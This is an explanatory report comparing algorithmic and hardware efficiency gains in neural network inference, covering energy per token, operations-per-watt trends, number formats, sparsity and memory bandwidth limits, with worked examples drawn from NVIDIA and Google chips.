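# Comparing algorithmic and hardware efficiency gains in neural network inference

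## What is being compared when algorithms and chips are both said to have improved?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers, and inference is running the trained network to get an answer. A developer trains a network once, but users may run it billions of times, so inference can become the bigger expense. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) cites an estimate that inference makes up as much as 90% of the cost.

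*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of inference falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year for a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Part of that fall comes from networks and methods that need less computation to reach a fixed level of performance, and the algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which that computation has fallen. Another part comes from chips that do a fixed amount of computation with less energy or for less money, and the hardware efficiency gain is the factor by which that energy or price has fallen. Sellers' profit margins also change, which complicates any comparison based on prices.

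Algorithmic gains are measured at fixed performance, and hardware gains at fixed computation. Much of the difficulty in comparing them comes from the units.

### Operations, joules and chips

An operation is one multiplication or one addition. Neural networks mostly do these in pairs, multiplying an incoming number by a parameter and then adding the product to a running total. Engineers call the pair a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and count it as two operations. Desislavov and colleagues follow that convention, but an author who counts MACs will report half the number for the same network. The abbreviations are also easy to confuse. "FLOPs" with a small s usually means an amount of work (floating-point operations), while "FLOPS" with a capital S means a speed (floating-point operations per second).

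A joule is a unit of energy, a watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour is 3,600 joules. Chipmakers advertise efficiency in operations per watt, which is short for operations per second per watt. The seconds cancel, so the figure equals operations per joule. TOPS/W is the same measure in trillions of operations. Its inverse is energy per operation, usually given in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so 1 TOPS/W equals 1 picojoule per operation. Energy per answer is the number of joules used to complete one query or task, however many operations it takes.

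The number format, or precision, is how many bits represent each number. Sixteen bits (FP16), eight (FP8 or INT8) and four (FP4) are common in inference. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, but can reduce accuracy. NVIDIA lists its H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Even for a single chip, an operations-per-watt figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more if the format isn't stated.

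A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The name once gave the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the flow of current, but it no longer matches a physical length. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* describes 7-nanometre transistors with 15-nanometre gates. *The Node Is Nonsense* reports that the gates at Intel's 22-nanometre node were 26 nanometres long, and quotes the Intel veteran Paolo Gargini as saying that the number had by then "absolutely no meaning". The name still identifies a generation, and a later generation generally uses less energy for the same operation.

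Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak operations per second that a real workload achieves. *The Framework Tax* (2023), a paper on why laboratory efficiency gains in language software often vanish in deployment, uses this standard definition. Chips fall short of the peak mainly because they spend time waiting for data.

The measurement boundary is what a power figure includes, which may be one circuit block, the chip, the server or the whole data centre. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.10 watt-hours under a narrow boundary like those of earlier studies, and 0.24 watt-hours when processors, memory, idle machines and data-centre overhead were included.

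### From operations to energy

The two gains meet in a short identity:

energy per answer = operations per answer × energy per operation

Better algorithms shrink the first factor and better chips shrink the second. The identity is true by definition so long as "energy per operation" means the average over the actual run. That average depends on the workload, so a specification sheet cannot supply it. Manufacturers publish peak speed and rated power, and dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation of a chip running flat out. Desislavov and colleagues use exactly this ratio and judge it accurate enough for following trends, which is a fair defence if utilization stays about the same from one year to the next. For the energy of a particular answer, two more terms have to go in:

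energy per answer = operations per answer × energy per operation at peak × (share of rated power drawn ÷ utilization) × (energy inside the boundary ÷ energy of the chip)

The utilization term is a ratio because a chip running at a tenth of its peak speed uses far more than a tenth of its peak power. The chip draws some of this power, called static power, even when it is idle.

Language models write in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of a word. For each token, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 20 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 20 billion = 4×10^10 operations per token. Only active parameters count because many models, called mixtures of experts, divide their parameters into groups and use only some of the groups for any one token. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as the production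 of tokens from energy, gives the same rule and also counts only active parameters for such models.

NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second at up to 700 watts, with an asterisk noting that the speed assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a set pattern. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) points out that the speed for ordinary arithmetic is half that, 989 trillion. *Position* lists the full 1,979 trillion as the peak, so efficiency estimates could differ by a factor of two depending on which speed is used. At the lower speed, the H100 performs 989 trillion ÷ 700, or about 1.4×10^12, operations per joule.

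The first line below is the identity alone. The other lines add Epoch AI's rough assumptions for a commercial service: 10% utilization, 70% of rated power, and 1,500 watts of server and data-centre capacity for every 700-watt chip.

| Term | Factor | Joules per token | Joules for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations ÷ peak operations per joule | – | 0.03 | 14 |
| Chip reaches 10% of peak speed | × 10 | 0.28 | 142 |
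| Chip draws 70% of rated power | × 0.7 | 0.20 | 99 |
| Server, cooling and other overhead | × 2.1 | 0.42 | 212 |

The peak figure is therefore too low by a factor of about 15. People outside a company don't know any of the three corrections well. Epoch AI took the 70% from experiments by Microsoft Azure researchers and calls the 10% a rough assumption. The overhead has some independent support. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips.

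Even the figure of 212 joules, about 0.06 watt-hours, excludes the energy used to process the input, which for a long document can exceed the energy used to generate the answer. In Epoch AI's estimate for a larger model, GPT-4o, an input of 10,000 tokens raised the energy of a query from 0.3 to around 2.5 watt-hours. The 212 joules also exclude the energy used by machines kept idle in case demand surges.

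Measurements roughly agree with the example. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 46 models on H100s and newer B200s. At its lowest-energy setting on B200s, Qwen 3 235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, used about 0.4 joules per token on hard science questions. That is about thirteen times what the H100's 16-bit peak implies for a model of its size, even though the B200 is newer and the model ran with 8-bit numbers. This figure covers only the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks inference hardware, warns in its reference page *Energy per token* that chip-only and whole-facility figures "are not interchangeable", so the close match with the table's 0.42 is partly luck.

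### The same identity in money

Prices obey a similar rule, with one addition:

price per answer = operations per answer × price per operation ÷ (1 − seller's margin)

Here the price per operation is what the seller pays for computation, and the margin is the share of the customer's price that the seller keeps as profit. Epoch AI put the rent of an H100 at about $2 an hour. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed, a dollar buys 1.8×10^18 operations, so a million tokens from the 20-billion-parameter model would cost the seller about 2 cents. At 10% utilization they would cost 22 cents, and a seller with a 50% margin would charge 45 cents.

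Analysts often do this calculation in reverse, inferring utilization from a known price. Epoch AI did so for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone may download and sell access to. At the H100's 8-bit peak, a million tokens should have cost 22 cents, but the going rate was $3.50. If nobody made a profit, the chips must have run at about 6% of peak, which Epoch AI rounds to "roughly 10%". If half the price was profit, utilization would have been nearly 13%. Price data alone cannot separate margin from utilization. The zero-margin assumption rests on the argument that competition among sellers drives profits down, which seems reasonable for open models but much less so for a model with a single seller.

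### Why the gains multiply

The energy needed to produce an answer is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, so gains in the two multiply as well. If a new method needs a quarter of the operations and a new chip uses half the energy for each, the answer takes an eighth of the energy.

The best-known comparison of algorithmic and hardware gains is Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, published by OpenAI in May 2020. Hernandez and Brown measured the computation needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times fewer operations than in 2012. They compared this with the "original Moore's law rate" of hardware improvement, which gives an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

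The 44 measures the reduction in operations and includes no hardware gain, since a network trained in the same way needs as many operations on a chip from 2019 as on one from 2012. Readers often take the 11 to be part of the 44, an easy mistake because Hernandez and Brown's abstract says that, by contrast, Moore's law "would only have yielded an 11x cost improvement". One commenter on *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an online essay that opens with the result, asked whether hardware accounted for 11 of the 44, leaving just 4 for software. Another correctly replied that Moore's law makes computation cheaper but doesn't reduce how much of it an algorithm needs. If both gains applied in full, the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 × 11, or 484.

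The 484 deserves little weight, because only one of its factors, the 44, was measured. The other factor, 11, is calculated from an assumed doubling every two years over seven years (2 to the power 3.5 is 11.3), not from a comparison of actual chips.

The product of the two gains also doesn't divide neatly into shares, because the dollars saved by each depend on which is applied first. If a training run cost $484 in 2012 and $1 in 2019, applying the better algorithm first cuts the bill to $11, saving $473 and leaving $10 for the chips to save. Applying the chips first saves $440 and leaves $43 for the algorithm, so the chips now appear to matter more. Counting doublings avoids this problem because the count is the same in either order. The 44-fold algorithmic gain is about five and a half doublings and the 11-fold hardware gain is about three and a half, so by this measure algorithms supplied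 around 60% of the improvement.

All this assumes that the hardware gain is the same for every algorithm, but it varies widely across real models. Chung and colleagues found that, at equal response speeds, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy per token than the older H100 across language models. It used 82% less for one version of Qwen 3 235B, and 53% more in one case. The gain from an algorithm also depends on the hardware. Qwen 3 235B activates fewer parameters per token than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 32B, yet it used more energy per token because it does not fit in one chip's memory and had to be spread over several. A crossed comparison, which runs both the old and the new algorithm on both the old and the new hardware, would reveal such effects.

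Some improvements also don't clearly belong to either factor. Better serving software can raise utilization on the same chip with the same model. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from utilization and from shorter number formats, so their 44-fold figure includes neither. An analyst who starts from total cost and divides out only the improvement in chips' peak efficiency will credit both gains to algorithms.

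Finally, the 44-fold figure concerns training. Hernandez and Brown chose training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the cost of running them. For inference they gave a couple of data points, including an 18-fold fall over five years in the operations needed to classify an image with AlexNet's accuracy, and thought training and inference efficiency might be improving at similar rates. Later work has used prices to estimate inference gains. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall in prices of about threefold a year to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate of 3.22-fold a year from the same line of work, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

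### What the comparison is for

People compare efficiency figures to choose a chip, judge a new method or track progress over the years. A figure that works for one of these purposes can be unsuitable for another.

A buyer wants to know what a particular model will cost to run on the machines now for sale, at the speed users expect. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* gives these costs. At one speed setting, a million tokens cost $0.052 on a B200 and $0.154 on an H100. At a faster setting, with fewer users sharing the machine, they cost $0.094 and $0.298. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the B200's threefold advantage comes from the process node, the memory, the software or the rent. The 44-fold gain in training doesn't help the buyer compare chips, because it applies to all of them.

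Judging a new method requires knowing where its advantage comes from. If a novel circuit on a 7-nanometre process beats a conventional one on a 28-nanometre process, some or all of its lead may come from the manufacturing process. This is the node confound, in which a difference caused by the manufacturing process is credited to a design or algorithm. Software-only methods avoid this problem, but their operation counts often fail to predict speed on real machines. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows that model rankings can change with the measure of efficiency, and concludes that no single measure is enough. Even with a single direct measure, the result can depend on operating conditions. Chung and colleagues compared the energy use of 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models at different batch sizes, the batch being the set of requests a server handles at once. With batches of 8 to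 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, but with batches of 65 to 256 it used less in eleven out of twelve.

Tracking progress requires dates, which buyers and people judging a method mostly don't need. A threefold gain amounts to 73% a year if two years separate the chips and 44% a year if three do. Announcement, first shipment and general availability can be many months apart, so the rate depends on which date is used. Dating a chip or method by something other than when it became available causes an error called the date confound. Estimating algorithmic progress from falling prices also requires a hardware deflator, the yearly hardware improvement by which the total cost decline is divided to leave the algorithmic part. If the price of a fixed result falls sixfold in a year, the algorithmic gain is fourfold with a deflator of 1.5 and threefold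 with a deflator of 2.

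## How fast have chips improved in operations per watt, and what does that figure leave out?

Analysts usually take the hardware deflator from the trend in operations per watt. Published rates of improvement range from 26% to 40% a year, which compound over ten years to tenfold and nearly thirtyfold gains. The choice of rate alone can therefore change the estimated algorithmic gain by a factor of three.

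### The published rates

Operations per watt doubled every two years among the best AI chips available at each date, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At 16 bits, the most efficient chips were Meta's MTIA, with up to 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, and NVIDIA's H100, with up to 1.4 trillion. The most efficient chip can be far from the fastest. The MTIA's peak speed is less than a fifth of the H100's.

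Efficiency improved more slowly at 32 bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that it doubled every 3.0 years (range 2.7 to 3.3) across 43 chips, or about 26% a year. Peak speed grew faster than efficiency, doubling every 2.3 years, because newer chips also drew more power.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that 16-bit operations per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% interval 1.25 to 1.43) among machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up between 2019 and 2025. The power in this figure is for the whole installation, including servers, network switches, cooling and power conversion as well as chips.

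All three rates divide peak speed by maximum power, and none comes from running a neural network.

Number format explains much of the gap between 26% and 40%. Modern AI chips have matrix units (NVIDIA calls them tensor cores) that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. The H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second with them, but only 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations. A trend based on 32-bit operations leaves out the matrix units and can rank chips in the wrong order for AI work. NVIDIA's L40, a graphics and AI chip, has the best 32-bit efficiency in Epoch AI's data, at 0.30 trillion operations per second per watt, about three times the H100's. At 16 bits, the H100 is more than twice as efficient as the L40, at 1.4 trillion compared with 0.6 trillion.

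Whole supercomputers improve more slowly than the best chips partly because of the equipment around the chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year. Their sample also covers the fastest machines rather than the most efficient, and dates each by when it started running. When an owner had not reported a machine's power use, they estimated it from the number and type of chips, assuming a fixed ratio between chip power and the power of other computing equipment. Their rate therefore depends heavily on chip specifications and is only a weak check on the other two rates.

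Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries from September 2026, still puts the improvement in operations per watt at roughly 40% a year. NVIDIA's recent flagship chips appear to have improved more slowly than that at 16 bits. The A100 of 2020 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per watt, according to slides from a 2022 talk hosted by ACM, the computing society. The H100 reached 1.4 trillion per watt about 28 months later, a gain of 29% a year. Epoch AI lists the B300, released in August 2025, at 2,500 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA rates it at more than 1,000 watts, so the gain since the H100 is at most about 22% a year. A 40% annual gain would have required the B300 to draw less than 670 watts. Much of the B300's extra capability is in 4-bit arithmetic, which a 16-bit trend doesn't count.

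For the years since 2020, a 16-bit deflator of about 1.3 fits these machines better than 1.4. Whether to add the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic is a separate decision that matters more than the choice between 1.3 and 1.4.

### What an operation costs

Shorter numbers save energy because multiplying them takes much smaller circuits. In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published a table of the energy used per operation, which chip designers still use. In his 2023 talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, reprinted the table with chip areas added. All the figures are for a 45-nanometre process, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values.

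| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 16-bit integer addition | 0.05 | 67 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
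| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory (8 KB) | 5 | – |
| Reading 32 bits from external memory (DRAM) | 640 | – |

Multiplying two 32-bit integers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying two 8-bit ones, although the numbers are only four times as long. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Addition goes through the digits only once, so the energy it uses grows roughly in proportion to length.

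Arithmetic can be a small part of a processor's energy use. The processor also has to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs, which Dally puts at 30 picojoules per instruction. That is twenty times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a 16-bit multiplication and addition together. The ratio is far higher on a general-purpose ARM processor, where an instruction takes about 250 picojoules and a 16-bit addition about 0.03.

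Matrix units spread the overhead of each instruction over hundreds of operations. The arithmetic in NVIDIA's 8-bit matrix instruction uses 160 picojoules, and the overhead adds only about 16%.

### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Dally's best-known chart shows the inference speed of a single NVIDIA chip rising from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100, a gain of just over 1,000 times. The largest proportional jump from one chip to the next came in 2017, when the V100 introduced matrix units and raised the figure from 21 to 125 trillion.

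The thousandfold gain that people often quote as an efficiency gain is a gain in speed per chip. The H100 also uses 700 watts, about three times the K20X's rated 235. The chart's axis refers to 8-bit operations, but the K20X's figure is its 32-bit speed. The H100's figure assumes sparsity, so it includes the multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

The next table compares operations per second per watt of rated power for the K20X at 32 bits and the H100 in several formats. The yearly rates use Epoch AI's release dates for the two chips, which are just under ten years apart.

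| H100 figure | Trillion operations per second | Gain per chip | Gain per watt | Gain per watt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 67 | 17× | 6× | 19% |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 990 | 250× | 84× | 57% |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,980 | 500× | 170× | 68% |
| 8-bit, counting skipped operations | 4,000 | 1,000× | 340× | 81% |

The same two chips can therefore give a yearly improvement of anywhere from 19% to 81%. Only the lowest rate compares like with like, but it understates what users gained, because almost nobody runs a large network on an H100's ordinary 32-bit units.

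Dally attributes the thousandfold gain to four sources, whose factors multiply to 1,000. The doublings in the next table can be compared with those used earlier for Hernandez and Brown's results.

| Source of gain | Factor | Doublings | Must the network change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 to 8 bits | 16× | 4.0 | Yes, its numbers must be shortened |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix units | 12.5× | 3.6 | No |
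| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nm | 2.5× | 1.3 | No |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1.0 | Yes, half its parameters must be zero |

The factor for sparsity is the ratio between the H100's two advertised speeds. Horowitz's table supports the factor of 16 for number formats. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules, about 15 times the 0.3 picojoules needed for an 8-bit multiplication added to a 32-bit running total.

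The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the same total differently, into factors of 4 for precision, 100 for architecture and 2.5 for process and clock speed. The 4 is the reduction in the length of the numbers, and the 16 is roughly the reduction in the resources needed to multiply them. Both figures are defensible, but number formats contribute four doublings if the 16 is used and two if the 4 is used.

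The boundary between formats and instructions is also blurry because the gains from each depend on the other, as Dally's own energy figures show. With a separate instruction for every multiply-accumulate, a 32-bit operation takes 34.6 picojoules, 30 of them overhead. Shortening the numbers to 8 bits reduces the total to 30.3 picojoules, a 12% saving. Switching to matrix instructions while keeping 32-bit numbers would reduce it to about 5 picojoules, a sevenfold gain, and doing both reduces it to about 0.35, a hundredfold gain. Short numbers save little energy while the overhead remains, so most of their apparent benefit depends on the matrix units. Separate factors of 16 and 12.5 don't reflect this dependence, and their product of 200 is twice the gain calculated from the energy figures.

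Dally's factors account for gains in speed, some of which NVIDIA obtained by letting the chip draw more power, so they can't be applied to operations per watt either. The factors for formats, instructions and sparsity multiply to 400, more than the entire 340-fold gain per watt. If they did apply, the move from a 28-nanometre to a 5-nanometre process would have made chips less efficient, which is implausible.

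### Are shorter numbers a hardware gain?

A faster process or a better instruction lets a chip run an existing network more efficiently with no change to the network. Short number formats and sparsity help only if someone alters the network to use them. By Dally's figures, the gains that need no change to the network multiply to a factor of 31, and the gains that require a change multiply to 32. On this account, about half of the doublings in this hardware trend depended on work on the networks.

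Converting a network from 32 to 16 bits is usually routine, but going lower means choosing how to map a wide range of values onto a few levels. An 8-bit format has at most 256 levels and a 4-bit format has 16, so a few very large values can leave most of the others rounded to the same number. The Next Platform quotes Dally as saying that with a plain move from 8 to 4 bits "our accuracy will drop precipitously". His team's remedy, VS-Quant, gives every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. It combines an algorithm, which can be applied to a finished network or used with retraining, with extra circuitry, which added 0.8% to energy use on a test chip.

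Sparsity on NVIDIA's chips requires two of every four neighbouring parameters to be zero. Developers achieve this by removing the least important parameters and usually retraining the rest. A network that hasn't been modified this way doesn't gain the factor of two.

How an analyst counts skipped operations also determines whether the saving is credited to the chip or the network. If the count includes every operation in the original network, even multiplications by zero, the chip appears twice as efficient. If it includes only the operations performed, the network needs fewer operations and the chip's efficiency is unchanged. Either method works, but combining the lower operation count with the chip's higher advertised speed counts the saving twice.

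The error can be much larger than a factor of two. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (Jokic, Azarkhish et al., 2021) lists a 2016 research chip called EIE at 0.17 trillion operations per second per watt. Counting the operations the chip skips raises the figure to 5.0 trillion, about thirty times as high for the same work.

One sensible rule is to count a gain as hardware if an unmodified network gets it. An ordinary 32-bit network gains a factor of 17 in peak speed by moving from a K20X to an H100, or about 126 if the user lets the chip round its inputs to NVIDIA's 19-bit format. A sparse 8-bit network would gain little on a K20X, which has no fast 8-bit arithmetic. The new chip and the modified network together gain a factor of 1,000. Much of that gain requires both, so assigning it wholly to chips or wholly to algorithms is a matter of convention.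 Hernandez and Brown's algorithmic gain excludes number formats, so pairing it with a 32-bit hardware trend leaves out the gain from formats.

### Better transistors or better designs?

Even gains that need no change to the network have more than one cause. A new chip may be better because its designers had better ideas or because they had more and better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate these causes. They used the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 graphics chips to build a model of the performance and efficiency that a chip's process node, size, clock speed and power allow. Dividing a chip's actual gain by the gain the model predicts leaves what they call the chip specialization return:

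chip specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the chip's physical properties

A return of 1 means that a new chip improved exactly as much as its transistors would predict. The returns they found were mostly small:

- Chips designed solely to mine Bitcoin improved 510-fold in speed per unit of area over less than four years. Better transistors account for 307-fold, leaving a return of about 1.7.
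- Graphics chips became 4.7 to 7.5 times as energy-efficient over six years on five benchmarks drawn from three popular games, with returns between 0.99 and 1.47.
- Video-decoding chips improved up to 34-fold in energy efficiency, but the best ones had returns below 1, so they did less with their transistors than the oldest chip in the comparison.

Neural networks were an exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared published systems that ran two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, on reconfigurable chips called FPGAs. Energy efficiency improved 14-fold for AlexNet and 7-fold for VGG-16, and the specialization return rose up to sixfold. All the chips used 28- or 20-nanometre processes, so transistors had little room to improve.

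The return also includes gains from outside chip design. One of the systems used the Winograd transform, which counts as an algorithmic gain because it gets the same result from a network's filters with fewer multiplications. Fuchs and Wentzlaff define the return to include algorithms, programming tools and circuit design. Their method is good at removing the effect of transistors, but it doesn't separate the remaining sources of improvement from one another.

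Dally's account seems to contradict Fuchs and Wentzlaff's, since he attributes a factor of only 2.5 out of 1,000 to the manufacturing process. The difference is partly due to the workload. Neural networks let designers replace 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones and separate instructions with large matrix multiplications, while rendering a game offers few chances to do either. They also seem to count extra transistors differently. A newer process fits many more arithmetic units on a chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit the larger transistor budget to physics, while Dally appears to credit much of what NVIDIA built with it to instructions and number formats. The 2.5 is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the gain would have been lost if manufacturing had stood still.

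Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected returns for neural networks to level off as the field matured, as they had for games and video. Gains from smaller number formats in particular may level off, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

### An old TPU against a new GPU

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip built only for inference with 8-bit numbers. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (Marinella, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) gives its efficiency as about 2.3 TOPS/W. The H100, released in 2022 on a much more advanced process, achieves 1.4 TOPS/W at 16 bits. Compared directly, these figures suggest that chips have become less efficient.

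The number format accounts for a factor of two. At 8 bits the H100 reaches 1,980 trillion operations per second, or 2.8 TOPS/W.

The choice between measured and rated power accounts for nearly another factor of two. The TPU's 2.3 is its peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second divided by the roughly 40 watts that Google measured on a busy chip, whose rated maximum was 75 watts. The H100's 1.4 and 2.8 use its rated maximum of 700 watts. The table below estimates the H100's actual draw in service at about 70% of its rated power, an assumption from Epoch AI's work on ChatGPT.

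| Basis of comparison | TPU (TOPS/W) | H100 (TOPS/W) | H100 ÷ TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usually quoted: TPU at 8 bits and measured power, H100 at 16 bits and rated power | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Both at 8 bits, power definitions still mixed | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Both at 8 bits and rated power | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Both at 8 bits and power drawn in use | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

In the fairest rows, the H100 is about twice as efficient as the TPU, an improvement of roughly 10% a year over seven years. This is still well below any published trend, because the TPU was unusually efficient for its time. It had no circuits for longer number formats and ran a narrow range of programs. The power figures also favour the TPU, because they exclude its external memory, while the H100's 700 watts include the memory stacked beside the processor. Even when the units match, comparing a specialised chip with a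 flexible one gives little information about the general rate of hardware progress.

NVIDIA's figures aren't consistent either. The 2022 slides hosted by ACM give the A100 3.12 TOPS/W at 8 bits, which is its speed with sparsity divided by its rated power. The same calculation gives 5.7 for the H100, but Dally's 2023 slides give 9. That figure may be based on measured power, since it would be correct if the chip drew about 440 watts at its full sparse speed. Calculated the same way for both chips, efficiency rose 1.8-fold in one generation, but comparing 3.12 with 9 would suggest that it had almost tripled.

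### Correcting for the length of the numbers

Some authors try to remove the effect of number formats by counting bit-operations, or operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The TPU's 2.3 TOPS/W at 8 bits becomes 18 trillion bit-operations per joule. The H100 gets about 23 trillion at either 8 or 16 bits, because halving the length of the numbers exactly doubles its peak speed. This removes the apparent decline since the TPU, even if only the H100's 16-bit speed is known, but the two chips' power figures are still defined differently.

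The correction assumes that energy use rises in proportion to the length of the numbers, which describes some chips well. Jokic and colleagues list a 2018 research chip, UNPU, at 3.1 TOPS/W with 16-bit parameters and 50.6 TOPS/W with 1-bit parameters. The gain is about sixteenfold, as the correction predicts, because UNPU processes each parameter one bit at a time. The energy needed to move data also rises roughly in proportion to length. But in Horowitz's table, the energy of a multiplication rises with the square of the length, so where multiplication uses most of the energy, the correction is too small and overstates the efficiency of chips that use short numbers. Some authors instead multiply the lengths of the two inputs together, which fits multiplication better but overcorrects for memory traffic.

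A count of bit-operations is also the same for integers and floating-point numbers of the same length, but in Horowitz's table a 32-bit floating-point addition takes nine times as much energy as a 32-bit integer addition. The H100's ordinary 32-bit units perform only 3 trillion bit-operations per joule, about an eighth as many as its matrix units, so the correction can't put different kinds of circuit on a common scale.

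The most doubtful assumption is that a network can work equally well with the shorter numbers. If a 4-bit network is less accurate than an 8-bit one, or needs more parameters to match it, then each 4-bit operation accomplishes less. Correcting for this requires testing both versions of the network on the same task, because the difference can't be determined from the chip alone.

### Peak and delivered efficiency

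Peak operations per watt describe a chip whose arithmetic units are all busy. To keep them busy, memory has to supply numbers fast enough. Engineers use the roofline model to work out when it can:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, and operations per byte is how much arithmetic the program does with each byte it reads. The graph of the formula is a sloping line that meets a flat ceiling, which is why it is called the roofline model. The H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes per second and performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a program has to do about 300 operations per byte to reach the ceiling.

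When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip reads every active parameter for each token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Each parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, so the chip does one operation per byte read, and an H100 can run at no more than 1/300 of its peak speed. Its power draw falls by much less than 300-fold, so each operation uses far more energy than it would at peak speed.

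Serving more users at once helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With a batch of 32 requests, the program does 32 operations per byte and the limit rises to about 11% of peak, close to the 10% utilization that Epoch AI assumed for ChatGPT. Reaching the full peak would take a batch of about 300, even ignoring the stored record of each conversation, which the chip must read separately for every user. Larger batches also make each user wait longer. Within a single query, the chip can be much more efficient when reading the prompt than when writing the answer, because it processes many of the prompt's tokens together and reuses each parameter for all of them.

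A chip's performance per watt can depend heavily on its memory. Marinella and colleagues report that Google's TPU delivered 30 times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's K80, a graphics chip of its day, and would have delivered an estimated 70 times with the K80's memory system. Changing the memory would have left the TPU's arithmetic units, and therefore its peak speed, unchanged.

Over the long run, memory bandwidth in Epoch AI's data doubled about every four years and 32-bit arithmetic speed every 2.3 years, so the number of operations a program must perform per byte transferred to reach peak speed doubled roughly every five years. A trend in peak operations per watt will therefore tend to overstate the improvement for programs limited by memory bandwidth.

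The most recent data instead suggest that a deflator based on peak speed now misses a sizeable hardware gain in inference. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Total 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of computing speed rose by almost 80%. Li's measure, set out in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips. Neither growth figure measures energy use.

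Moving data takes energy as well as time. In Horowitz's table, reading 32 bits from external memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers. If a chip reads a 32-bit parameter and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition, the read uses over 99% of the energy. Arithmetic and memory use equal amounts only when the chip uses each parameter about 140 times. At 8 bits, the read takes a quarter as much energy and the arithmetic about a fifteenth, so the chip has to use each parameter over 500 times for the two to be equal. Shorter numbers therefore save energy on both but increase memory's share of the total. Current AI chips use a more efficient kind of external memory than the one in the table, so the thresholds have changed, but designers still put much effort into keeping data close to the arithmetic circuits.

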